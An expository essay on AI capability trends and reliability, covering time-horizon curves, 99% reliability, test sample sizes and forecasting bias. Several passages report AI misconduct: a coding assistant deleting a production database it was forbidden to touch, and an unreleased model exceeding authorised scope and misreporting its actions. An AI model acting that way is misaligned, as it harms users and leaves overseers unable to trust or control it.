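Holmes and Schmitt (2026) fitted both curves to the same results in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*. The data came from MathArena and covered 3,840 attempts at 50 recent problems from Project Euler, a website that publishes mathematical problems which people solve partly by programming. Holmes and Schmitt defined the human time for each problem as the geometric mean of the five fastest solution times, counted from the problem's publication.

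To test for a constant hazard, Holmes and Schmitt sorted the problems by human time, divided them into six equal groups and calculated each model's success rate in each group. If the hazard is constant, the logarithm of the success rate falls linearly with human time, from a success rate of 100% at zero minutes. The line fitted well for most of the 22 models and settings tested this way, with a median R² of 0.92. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, R² was 0.994 and the half-life was 4.07 hours, close to the logistic curve's 50% horizon of 4.28 hours. The fit was much worse for some others, including GPT-5.1 (0.47) and GPT-5 (0.65), and Holmes and Schmitt could not explain why.

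These results show that constant hazard describes the middle of the curve reasonably well. The results can't show that it fits better than the logistic curve, because Holmes and Schmitt did not score the two on the same measure of fit. They also dropped any group in which a model solved nothing, because zero has no logarithm, and this removed some of the evidence from the hardest tasks. The half-life also depends on the number of groups. GPT-5.4's is 3.8 hours with five groups and 5.0 hours with eight.

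The study provides even less evidence about 99% success rates. Several models made four attempts per problem, so each group contained about 33 attempts, and a single failure would lower a group's success rate to 97%.

Holmes and Schmitt add that Project Euler is not an ideal test of Ord's explanation, because a problem often depends on one good idea and little can go wrong afterwards. They mention more direct support from MATH², a benchmark whose problems each combine several mathematical skills. The success rate on combined problems was roughly the product of the success rates on the separate skills, as expected if every step has to succeed.

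Ord himself has since abandoned constant hazard. A reanalysis of METR's data used the Weibull curve,

chance of success = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*),

which is the same as constant hazard when *k* is 1. If *k* is below 1, the apparent hazard falls as tasks get longer, and if it is above 1, the hazard rises. The estimates were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, which convinced Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that his original model was too optimistic about short tasks and too pessimistic about long ones.

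The Weibull and logistic curves fit METR's data about equally well, with the logistic slightly ahead. They also did similarly well when METR used them to predict each family of tasks from the others. But Ord reports that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is only a twentieth of the logistic curve's. The gap is smaller if both curves pass through the same 50% and 80% horizons. For Mythos Preview, a Weibull curve through those two points has a *k* of 0.69 and a 99% horizon of about two minutes, half the logistic figure. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". That seems right, since the only evidence available is how well the curves fit the middle of the data, and all the candidates fit well there.

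### When the 99% horizon might reach eight hours

Suppose a company wants a model that completes a full day's work 99% of the time. Under constant hazard, the model needs a 50% horizon of 8/0.0145, or about 552 hours. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is 16 hours, so it would have to double 5.1 times. That would take 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months, roughly the recent rate. Under the logistic curve with its steepness unchanged, the model needs a horizon of about 1,840 hours, which is 6.8 doublings or 27 months. Under the Weibull curve, it would take 31 months.

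Counting from May 2026, when METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, those periods end in January, August and December 2028. The agreement to within a year is less reassuring than it looks, because all three dates depend on the same assumptions:

| Assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The 50% horizon was 16 hours | This is a lower bound |
| It doubles every four months into 2028 | Recent data support the rate but can't guarantee it |
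| The curve is right near 99% | Untested |
| The curve keeps its shape as models improve | Some support between 50% and 80%, untested at 99% |
| Human time continues to predict difficulty | Untested beyond about 30 hours |
| The company's tasks resemble METR's | Untested for most kinds of work |

The forecast depends even more on the doubling time than on the curve. With the older estimate of seven months, constant hazard gives 36 months and the logistic curve gives 48. The faster rate has held up so far. It implies a horizon of 32 hours by September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra's was about 40 hours then, although on different tasks. But the forecast runs into 2028, when growth in computing power may slow. Whitfill and colleagues say a slowdown would delay high-reliability horizons the most.

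There is some evidence that the curve keeps its shape. Between 2019 and 2025, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. If the curve had been getting steadily steeper or flatter, the two would have grown at different rates. METR later found that logistic curves predicted results on unseen tasks better when all models shared one steepness than when each had its own. This finding also suggests that much of the difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview at 99% is noise.

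A weaker point in these conversions is the assumption that human time predicts difficulty for AI. The 99% horizons of 4 and 14 minutes both fall in the range of 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that it predicts difficulty poorly. The required 50% horizons of 552 and 1,840 hours, about three and eleven months of full-time work, are far longer than any task in METR's suite, which had none over 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian also cite work on a broad range of economically relevant tasks in which human time predicted AI success poorly, and the conversions would mean little for jobs like those.

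### Why nobody can measure a 99% horizon yet

METR says measuring 99% horizons would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. A standard calculation gives the same number. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance (0.99^300) of passing all of 300 independent tasks, so passing them all is good evidence that a model's failure rate is below 1%. Passing 30 tasks would be weak evidence, because a model that fails 5% of the time would still have a 21% chance of passing them all.

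METR doesn't define the bands. If each spanned a fourfold range of lengths, covering tasks from one second to 30 hours would take about eight bands and 2,500 tasks, eleven times as many as METR's suite had. Running the existing tasks more often is no substitute, because a model's attempts at the same task usually all succeed or all fail. The tasks also have to differ from one another and resemble real work, or the benchmark may leave out the kind of task the model would fail in use.

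Faulty tasks are an even harder problem for measuring a 99% horizon. METR says that such a measurement would only work if far fewer than 1% of the tasks were broken, unfair or wrongly scored. If 2% were, a flawless model would score 98% at every task length, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero. SWE-bench Verified falls far short of this standard, since at least 16% of its problems have faulty tests.

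Errors in task length cause a similar problem. METR estimates that when an expert guesses a task's length instead of timing people, the guess is within a factor of four of the true length only 80% of the time. If a task labelled as four minutes really takes an hour, a model that fails it seems to have failed an easy task. At a 50% standard, that failure is one of many, but at 99% it might be the only one in a hundred tasks.

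A company can answer a question about its own work without solving all of these problems. To test whether an AI system succeeds 99% of the time on one type of one-hour job, the company needs a few hundred varied and carefully checked examples of that job. It doesn't need to fit a curve of success rate against task length.

### Whether the risk of failure is really constant

When a fitted curve has a *k* below 1, it is tempting to conclude that a model becomes safer as it gets further into a task, perhaps because the most dangerous decisions come early. But the same curve can arise when the risk is constant within every task and some tasks are riskier than others. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper. In an invented example, half of all tasks are unforgiving, with a half-life of one hour, and the other half are forgiving, with a half-life of 16 hours:

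| Task length | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on unforgiving tasks | 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
| Success on forgiving tasks | 96% | 92% | 84% | 71% |
| Average | 73% | 58% | 45% | 36% |

From the average alone, the model appears to have a 27% risk of failing in the first hour but only about 6% an hour between the fourth and eighth hours. The risk does not fall on any individual task. The average flattens because almost all the successes on long tasks come from the more forgiving tasks.

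*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a general version of this. If a logistic curve's 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon, the curve is compatible with a risk that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Mythos Preview's ratio is 0.19, so its curve can't show which of these is true, even if it were estimated more precisely.

Repeated attempts at the same task give more information about whether a model's risk of failure changes as it works. If the risk is constant, a model should be as likely to succeed twice at the same one-hour task as to succeed once at a two-hour task, provided tasks of both lengths have the same mix of difficulty. If the risk rises, success at the two-hour task should be less likely. Zhao made this comparison with METR's data and found no clear evidence of falling risk for any model. In the older data, there was evidence of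 rising risk for all five of the strongest models. In the newer data, that evidence disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

This is enough to reject the claim that METR's data show a falling risk, but it is weak evidence that the risk rises. Zhao's method assumes that the mix of difficulty doesn't change with task length, which nobody can check with these data. Zhao also offers another explanation, that difficulty for AI grows faster than human time, in which case long tasks would be disproportionately hard from the first minute. To distinguish this from a rising risk, researchers would need to test models on the same task cut to several lengths.

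Repairing mistakes lowers a model's hazard, but the hazard stays constant over the course of a task unless the model gets better or worse at making repairs. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in 1% of steps. If it never recovers, its half-life is 69 steps. If it notices and repairs half its mistakes, the half-life is 138 steps, and if it repairs nine in ten, 693. Holmes and Schmitt speculate that models may get worse at making repairs as a long attempt fills up with the model's own text and small missteps accumulate. But a model that has built good tests early in a project may catch more of its later mistakes.

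People's success rates seem to fall more slowly than AI's as tasks get longer. Ord noted that people in METR's data succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard rate, their success rate would drop to about 0.4% on 12-hour tasks, which are eight half-lives long, but it was still above 20%. People may be better at repairing their mistakes. But the human curve also pools people of different ability, which would flatten it just as mixing easy and hard tasks would.

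The cause of failures matters a lot when deciding whether to split an eight-hour task into eight parts and check each one. If failures come from slips that could happen in any hour, checking catches them early and a second attempt at that part will probably succeed. If they come from tasks the model cannot do, checking only reveals the failure sooner. Someone who gives a model a varied stream of tasks and wants to know how many will succeed can mostly ignore the cause, because the average curve already includes both kinds of failure.

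## What a capability trend can and cannot say about reliability in use

Suppose two AI systems both average 90% on the same set of tasks. System A always solves the same 90% of the tasks and always fails the rest. System B has a 90% chance of solving any given task each time it tries. A benchmark that runs each task once will give them about the same score, so they will appear at about the same level on a capability chart.

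Suppose two systems both average 90% on a benchmark. System A always solves the same 90% of tasks and fails the rest, while System B has an independent 90% chance of solving each task on each run. If evaluators run every task eight times, System A succeeds all eight times on 90% of the tasks, and System B does so on 43% (0.9⁸). If the evaluators instead count a task as solved when at least one of the eight runs succeeds, System A stays at 90% and System B rises to nearly 100%.

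A simple measure of consistency for a task with success rate *p* is

consistency = (2*p* − 1)²,

averaged over all tasks. It is 1 when a system always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. System A scores 1 and System B scores 0.64.

A less consistent system can sometimes be more useful. If failures are obvious and do little harm, as when a program won't run, a user of System B can try again, and two attempts will solve 99% of tasks. Trying again doesn't help with System A. But if failures are hard to spot, someone has to check all of System B's work because its mistakes could be anywhere, whereas a user of System A can learn which tasks to give to a person.

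### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

A team at Princeton University tested whether reliability has improved along with capability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide reliability into four dimensions, which they drew from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

| Dimension | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the system do the same thing when it repeats a task? | Five runs per task, comparing results, actions and costs |
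| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | Accuracy with reworded prompts, tool faults or reformatted data, as a share of normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it is right? | The model rates its own confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
| Safety | Does it break rules, and how badly? | Another language model reads the record of each run and grades any violations |

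The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the model works as an airline's customer-service agent and can change bookings and issue refunds. An earlier study had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used only the other 26.

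Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's short list of possible actions makes consistent behaviour easier, while GAIA's open-ended questions leave more ways to go wrong.

Some parts of reliability did improve. Newer models broke rules less often and were better calibrated, with stated confidence closer to their real accuracy. Claude models were the best calibrated, although every model was still overconfident on τ-bench.

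Good calibration isn't enough for a user to know which answers to check. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Finding the wrong answers this way also requires discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. On GAIA, discrimination did not improve noticeably, and it got worse in some of the newest models. On τ-bench, it generally improved, but for most models, keeping only the most confident answers still worked no better than keeping a random selection.

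Consistency of results remained low, and newer models did not reliably do better on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run, but in a different order. Many models also lost accuracy when the team reworded the instructions the way people really type, with abbreviations and typos. The losses were larger on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead to a completely different web search.

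Nearly all the models handled faults in their tools well, but this test may have been too easy. The test software triggered a fault in 20% of calls. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, the software itself then retried the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive retries. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so if the experiment followed the pseudocode, a fault would have reached the model in about 2% of calls.

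### How far the Princeton results can be trusted

The overall score omits safety, one of the areas with the clearest gains. Rabanser and colleagues left it out because an average could hide rare disasters. That is sensible, but it means the fall in rule-breaking doesn't count towards the score. Consistency of results makes up only a ninth of the score, while consistency of actions and costs together makes up two ninths. A model that always reached the right answer but took a different route each time would therefore lose marks, even though that variation matters to an auditor and not to someone who only needs the answer.

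A more serious problem is that consistency can fall when a model gets better. In this invented example, a new model is at least as good as an old one on each of ten tasks:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Always solves | 4 tasks | 7 tasks |
| Solves half the time | None | 3 tasks |
| Never solves | 6 tasks | None |
| Accuracy | 40% | 85% |
| Consistency | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Chance of solving a random task five times out of five | 40% | 71% |

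The old model gets a perfect consistency score partly because it fails some tasks every time. Rabanser and colleagues also found that some models were more consistent on harder GAIA questions, probably because they nearly always failed them. The same effect might explain some of small models' consistency. The measure in the last row of the table avoids this problem because repeated failure doesn't raise the score. It is also closer to what most users mean by reliability.

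Five runs are also too few to measure consistency precisely. A model with a true success rate of 50% on every task will tend, by luck alone, to succeed more often or less often than that in any five runs, so its expected consistency score is 0.2 instead of 0. The same effect would raise System B's expected score from 0.64 to 0.71. With only 26 tasks on τ-bench, a change in one task can move the average by up to four points out of 100.

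Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks, with one harness for each. They acknowledge that the benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do and that a different harness might have produced different results. Where a model allowed it, they turned off random word choice, which many users leave on, so consistency in everyday use may be lower than they measured. The 15 models they tested include small, cheap ones, and the newest is from May 2026, before GPT-6 Astra.

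The study compares models from several companies on two very different kinds of task, so it is good evidence that higher accuracy doesn't automatically bring an equal gain in reliability. It is much weaker evidence about how fast reliability is improving at the frontier or how reliable the latest models are.

### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

One objection to measuring reliability separately is that a model that never fails is consistent by definition. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but reply that it applies only at 100% accuracy, which current models are far from reaching on realistic tasks.

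The consistency formula shows how close to 100% a model has to be. For a given average accuracy, consistency is lowest when the model has the same success rate on every task, and highest when it always solves some tasks and never solves the others:

| Average accuracy | Lowest possible consistency | Highest possible consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.16 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 1 |
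| 99.9% | 0.996 | 1 |

An average accuracy of 70% is almost no guide to a model's consistency, but an average of 99% determines it almost completely. The objection is therefore right about consistency once a model is very accurate, even if the model is not perfect.

The objection doesn't work as well for the other dimensions. A score of 99% applies to the benchmark's own wording and tools, and the model might do much worse with different ones. Accuracy also treats all failures alike, so a misnamed folder and a deleted database would each count as one failed task. In 2025, a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a customer's production database, which its instructions had forbidden.

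### Reliability in OpenAI's own research

Benchmarks can only approximate real work, so data from actual use are valuable even when messy. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used coding agents between January and August. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded at their tasks, and grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need.

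In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam estimates from OpenAI's chart that the length of task the agents completed 80% of the time stayed near 15 minutes from January to July 2026. If it had doubled every four months, roughly the recent rate for METR's horizons, it would have reached about 42 minutes by July.

OpenAI describes the same data more favourably, saying that success rates generally rose across several groups of tasks. The two descriptions are compatible. For example, if success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 40% to 55%, that would be progress, but the task length at which success drops below 80% would not change.

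OpenAI also reports that researchers gave agents longer and higher-level work as the year went on. If a one-hour task in July was typically harder than a one-hour task in January, a flat line would hide some improvement. OpenAI could check for this by giving a sample of January's tasks to July's models.

The data probably also make the agents look more reliable than they were, because OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain and counted a task as a success even if a person had stepped in to help. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. If agents succeeded at 60% of all tasks of that length, they succeeded without help at fewer than 30%.

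Naam's reading is therefore good evidence that the growth in METR's horizons did not carry over directly to dependable work at OpenAI, but weak evidence that the agents did not improve. It covers one company for half a year, and Naam had a reason to emphasise the flat line because he was arguing against the idea that AI will soon improve itself explosively.

The flat line also doesn't mean the agents were of little use. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human time. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* contrasts Naam's argument with METR's finding that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. Both could be right, because a researcher who checks the results can benefit from an agent that often fails. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90%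 of the time but fails unpredictably otherwise may be a useful assistant, but isn't acceptable where its output takes effect without review.

### How many clean runs a low failure rate requires

Work without review often requires failures to be very rare, and testing for rare failures takes a large number of runs. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

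(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

For small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is almost exactly −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on a system's failure rate is 1%, so the record can't support a claim of a lower rate at that confidence level. That number of runs is in line with METR's estimate of how many tasks would be needed to measure a 99% horizon.

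| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 30 |
| 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

A company that handles 10,000 requests a day could see 300 clean test runs and still have up to 100 failures a day, because 300 clean runs support only the claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is less than about 1%. If one test run fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of runs, and the company needs around 475 runs to support the same claim.

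The benchmarks behind capability trends have too few tasks to measure very high reliability. Passing all 228 tasks in METR's early-2026 suite would show only that a model fails less than about 1.3% of the time on similar tasks. A steep trend doesn't make up for having too few tasks, because data on models improving from 50% to 90% success include no observations at 99.9%.

Repeated runs of the same tasks add little here too. If a model either passed every attempt at a task or failed every one, running 30 tasks ten times each would give only 30 independent results, with a bound of 10%.

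Some industries need failure rates too low to establish by testing alone. Rabanser and colleagues cite aviation's target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Supporting that target by testing alone would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Aviation engineers therefore also analyse how each part could fail and specify the conditions in which the system has to work.

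### What happens when conditions change

The 3/*n* bound applies only to the system that people tested, doing the kind of work they tested it on. Suppose a company tests a customer-service agent on 300 varied requests without a failure. In use, 5% of requests are of a type that was missing from the test, such as messages from customers who give false information. Nothing is known about how the agent handles those, so the upper bound on its overall failure rate is

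5% + 95% × 1% ≈ 6%.

A million clean runs on the original types of request would reduce this only to about 5%. To get below that, the company would need to test the missing type.

The system can also change, for example when a developer updates the model or a database starts to return dates in a different format. If the change is small, the old runs are still some evidence of reliability, but how much is a matter of judgement, and the formula no longer gives a guaranteed bound. The safest course is to restart the count from zero.

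Engineers in older fields define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain why this definition is hard to apply to AI agents. It requires a clear idea of what counts as a failure, but an agent can reach the right result in an unsafe way. It also requires a known mix of tasks and a fixed environment, which an agent that browses the web doesn't have. The researchers' tests measure useful aspects of an agent's behaviour but don't produce a failure rate that a user could rely on in new conditions.

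A company can get a more useful estimate of an agent's failure rate by limiting the agent's tasks. An agent that only handles address changes through one form has a much more stable mix of tasks than a general assistant. The company can then draw test cases from real requests, repeat the test after every update, and keep checking a random sample of the agent's work.

### Ability and conduct

A system can finish a task and still behave badly along the way, such as by breaking its instructions or misreporting what it did. Benchmarks often measure only whether it finishes. τ-bench, for example, marks an airline task as a success if the database ends up in the correct state. An agent that changed the right booking without verifying the customer's identity would pass, although someone posing as the customer could exploit the same shortcut. Rabanser and colleagues could detect such lapses only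 because they also examined the record of each run.

A model can become more capable while its conduct gets worse. In late September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But it did not reliably stay within the scope users had authorised, and it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done.

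OpenAI said that the previous release, GPT-6 Astra, was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Capability rose with both Astra and its successor, but conduct improved with Astra and worsened with its successor. These are OpenAI's own assessments, and two steps are too few to establish a trend in conduct, but they show that greater capability doesn't automatically bring better conduct.

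Capability and reliability may even be in tension. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that developers have to balance keeping a model within its scope against making it give up too easily. A model that stops at the first obstacle will rarely exceed its authority, but it will also fail many tasks. Training a model to persist may raise its benchmark scores and also make it more likely to go beyond what the user allowed.

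The fall in rule-breaking that Rabanser and colleagues found doesn't contradict OpenAI's experience. They tested models in simulated customer service on a few rules, mostly about payments, identity checks and unauthorised changes. The newest model they tested was several months older than GPT-6.1 Astra. They also used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as the judge, and it may have missed subtler violations by newer models.

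Conduct also needs more than an average score. Rabanser and colleagues calculate

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity),

where severity runs from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a serious one. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks and an agent that commits a serious one in 1% both score 0.99. Most companies would prefer the first if the serious violation meant deleting customers' records, so they need to see the frequency and the severity separately.

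### Which claims a capability trend supports

In the table, the trend is a rise in frontier models' scores or time horizons under comparable test conditions.

| Claim | Support from the trend | Reason or additional data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models can complete longer software tasks than they could in 2024 | Supported | The trend measures this directly |
| A task that models failed in 2024 is worth testing again | Supported | Many such failures have disappeared, though a new test has to show whether this one has |
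| If the trend continues, next year's models will do better on similar tests | Supported | The claim is conditional and limited to similar tests |
| A new model is more reliable than the one it replaces | Only with added data | Repeated runs of both models on the same tasks, including reworded versions |
| A model does a particular job correctly 99% of the time | Only with added data | At least 300 varied and carefully checked examples of that job, with no failures |
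| A model can do the job without review | Only with added data | The failure rate in real conditions, the severity of failures and the chance of catching them in time |
| AI speeds up a company's work | Only with added data | Finished output with and without AI, since gains on tests often shrink in practice |
| A model with twice the time horizon makes half as many mistakes | Not supported | A horizon gives the task length at one success rate, and 99% horizons depend on an untested curve |
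| A more capable model will stay within its authorised scope | Not supported | GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than its predecessor and worse in this respect |
| A serious failure is too rare to matter because average scores are high | Not supported | Averages don't show severity, and benchmarks have too few tasks to measure rare events |

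## Recording a forecast, checking it for anchoring and revising it

On 14 January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best AI model at the end of the year would have a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours on METR's software tasks. She gave a 20% chance that the figure would be below 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above 40. By early March she thought her forecast was much too low. Because she had recorded a measure, a date and a range, she could work out where the forecast had gone wrong, as she explains in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

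She had started from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about 5 hours and a rule of thumb that horizons double twice a year. That gave 20 hours, which she raised to 24 because recent progress might be faster. She later calculated what other rates would have given:

| Doubling time | Period it comes from | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 212 days | 2019–2025 | 16 hours |
| 6 months | Her rule of thumb | 20 hours |
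| 118 days | Since 2024 | 43 hours |
| 3.5 months | 2025 only | 54 hours |

She had taken the 118-day estimate seriously in January but had not done the calculation. She had also counted from January instead of 24 November, when Opus 4.5 came out, so she left out more than a month of growth.

The median is defensible, even though it looks like anchoring on a remembered rate. The geometric mean of 16 and 43 hours is about 26, so someone who weighted the slow and fast rates equally would have forecast close to her 24. The range is harder to defend because its upper end, 40 hours, was below what she would have gotten by extending a trend she found credible.

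### What to write down

Cotra's forecast had most of the entries that another person would need to check it. A complete record has nine:

| Entry | What to write |
|---|---|
| Claim | A quantity and a date, worded so that events could prove it wrong |
| Measure and version | The task suite, success rate, harness and scoring rule, and the date of the figures |
| Models compared | Their names and release dates, and whether unreleased models count |
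| Window | The first and last dates of the data, and the reason for starting there |
| Curve | The assumed shape of growth, and a rival shape that fits about as well |
| Interval | A range, and the probability that the answer falls inside it |
| Assumed causes | What is producing the growth and what could stop it |
| Expiry date | The day after which the forecast needs redoing |
| Results that would change it | Specific findings, chosen in advance |

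The date of the figures matters even over a few days. In March, METR corrected its estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours to 12, less than two weeks after publishing the original figure.

When a forecast states a cause, other people can test it before the forecast comes due. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. The doubling time reported in November 2026 was 3.6 months, which is also about 110 days, so the slowdown had not yet appeared. People can check whether it is coming by looking at how much of companies' spending on computing power goes to reinforcement learning.

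An expiry date is useful partly because the meaning of a measure can change. Cotra points out that a project that would take one person a month is easier to divide among several people than an hour of debugging. If models that handle 80-hour tasks could run much larger projects by dividing them up, their time horizons would rise sharply even if their ability on each part barely changed. She doubts that this will fully work, since dividing up a six-month project cleanly might take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed instead measuring the calendar time a large team would need.

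### Finding the assumption that matters most

Cotra's best-known forecast is the 2020 Biological Anchors report, which estimated when companies would have enough computing power to train artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its "anchors" are estimates of the computation required, mostly drawn from biology, such as the capacity of the human brain. The term is unrelated to anchoring bias. The report's central estimate was in the 2050s.

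Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that the reasoning behind Cotra's forecast has held up well but that the date probably has not. Progress did come mainly from more computing power, and Cotra predicted spending and chip prices fairly accurately. But she expected effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms) to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. About three-quarters of the shortfall, on a logarithmic scale, comes from her assumption that efficiency would improve by 30% a year, when it actually improved by about 200%.

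A simplified calculation shows why it mattered so much. Suppose AGI needs 10¹² times as much effective compute as the largest training run of 2020, and growth is constant. Then

years needed = 12 / log₁₀(annual growth factor).

At 3.6-fold growth this takes 22 years, and at 10.7-fold it takes 12. A tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by less than two years. The growth rate therefore deserved at least as much attention as the strange biological estimates that critics had concentrated on.

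Cotra had taken her efficiency figure mainly from one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She then lowered this rate because she expected progress on AGI to be slower than on a narrow task. Her mistake was to adjust the figure in the wrong direction, which is different from anchoring, where the adjustment is too small.

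She had acknowledged spending less time on this assumption than on any other major part of the model. A forecaster can avoid this problem by varying each assumption by a plausible amount and spending the most time on the one that changes the answer most. The assumption also needs a range. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised the model for using single values for important quantities, which made it overconfident.

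Nobody can check the central date against an outcome yet, because AGI has not arrived. Recalculating a later version of the model with measured growth rates gives 2030, but that only matches current opinion in one part of the field. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) still gave a median of 2050, though their definition of AGI was demanding and the date was conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists.

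### What reduces anchoring

The best-supported technique for countering anchoring is to argue against the starting value. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer tested it on 60 German car mechanics and dealers in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000). An experimenter showed each of them a ten-year-old Opel, told some that he thought it should sell for 2,800 marks and others 5,000, and asked what it was worth. Half of them first had to give arguments against his figure.

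| | Heard 2,800 | Heard 5,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no arguments | 2,520 | 3,563 | 1,043 |
| Argued against the figure | 2,783 | 3,130 | 347 |

The arguments removed two-thirds of the gap, whereas in earlier experiments warning people about anchoring or offering a prize for accuracy had not helped. But each of the four groups had only 15 people, so the true reduction could be much smaller or larger. The experimenter also gave people a hint by introducing the question with the remark that a friend thought the price too high or too low.

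A second experiment casts doubt on the technique as a remedy. Mussweiler and colleagues gave 31 students supposedly random starting values of 20% or 80% and asked how likely two political events were, including the re-election of Chancellor Helmut Kohl. Some students listed three reasons for a high answer, others listed three for a low one, and the rest listed none. Listing reasons for a high answer raised the estimates and listing reasons for a low one lowered them, but the gap between the estimates of students given 20% and those given 80% did not change significantly. Listing reasons can therefore increase the error if they support the side a person already leans towards, or if they oppose a starting value that was correct.

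In both experiments, participants gave their estimates moments after the arguments, so the results don't show how long the benefit lasts. The experimenters also supplied the question each time, and people may not remember to ask it themselves.

Writing down an estimate before looking at anyone else's keeps their numbers from influencing it. In January, Cotra put a 10% chance on AI fully automating AI research by the end of 2026. Several other forecasters then told her this seemed a bit high. By March she thought 10% was about right again. Other people's forecasts are evidence too, but because she had recorded her own figure, she could separate their influence from that of new results.

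A forecaster can also work from several starting points. The essay *Anchoring and Adjustment* recommends discarding an implausible first guess and briefly considering a figure that is clearly wrong in the opposite direction, though this is advice rather than an experimental finding. For a trend, a more systematic method is to calculate the answer from several published growth rates, as Cotra did afterwards.

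The same calculation works for the forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel made between 20 April and 11 May 2026. When the survey opened, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in just over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months, which was the rate from 2019 to 2025. A doubling time of four months would have given 6.4 hours. On 8 May, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, so nearly all the growth that the experts expected by December had already happened.

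The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only 1.2 doublings, so each doubling after 2026 would have to take more than two years. The panel may have anchored on the old rate or on the 1.5 hours, but its members may also have expected a slowdown or been cautious. Like the 2025 survey, this one can't distinguish between these explanations. There is therefore little evidence from AI forecasting itself, and the case for using these methods on AI trends rests mostly on studies of used cars and German politics.

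### Revising without overreacting

Forecasters can decide what a result would mean before they see it. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute described several hypothetical results to 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters, who predicted how much AI progress would accelerate in each case. Someone who has made a conditional forecast like this will find it harder to explain away an inconvenient result or to treat an expected one as a surprise.

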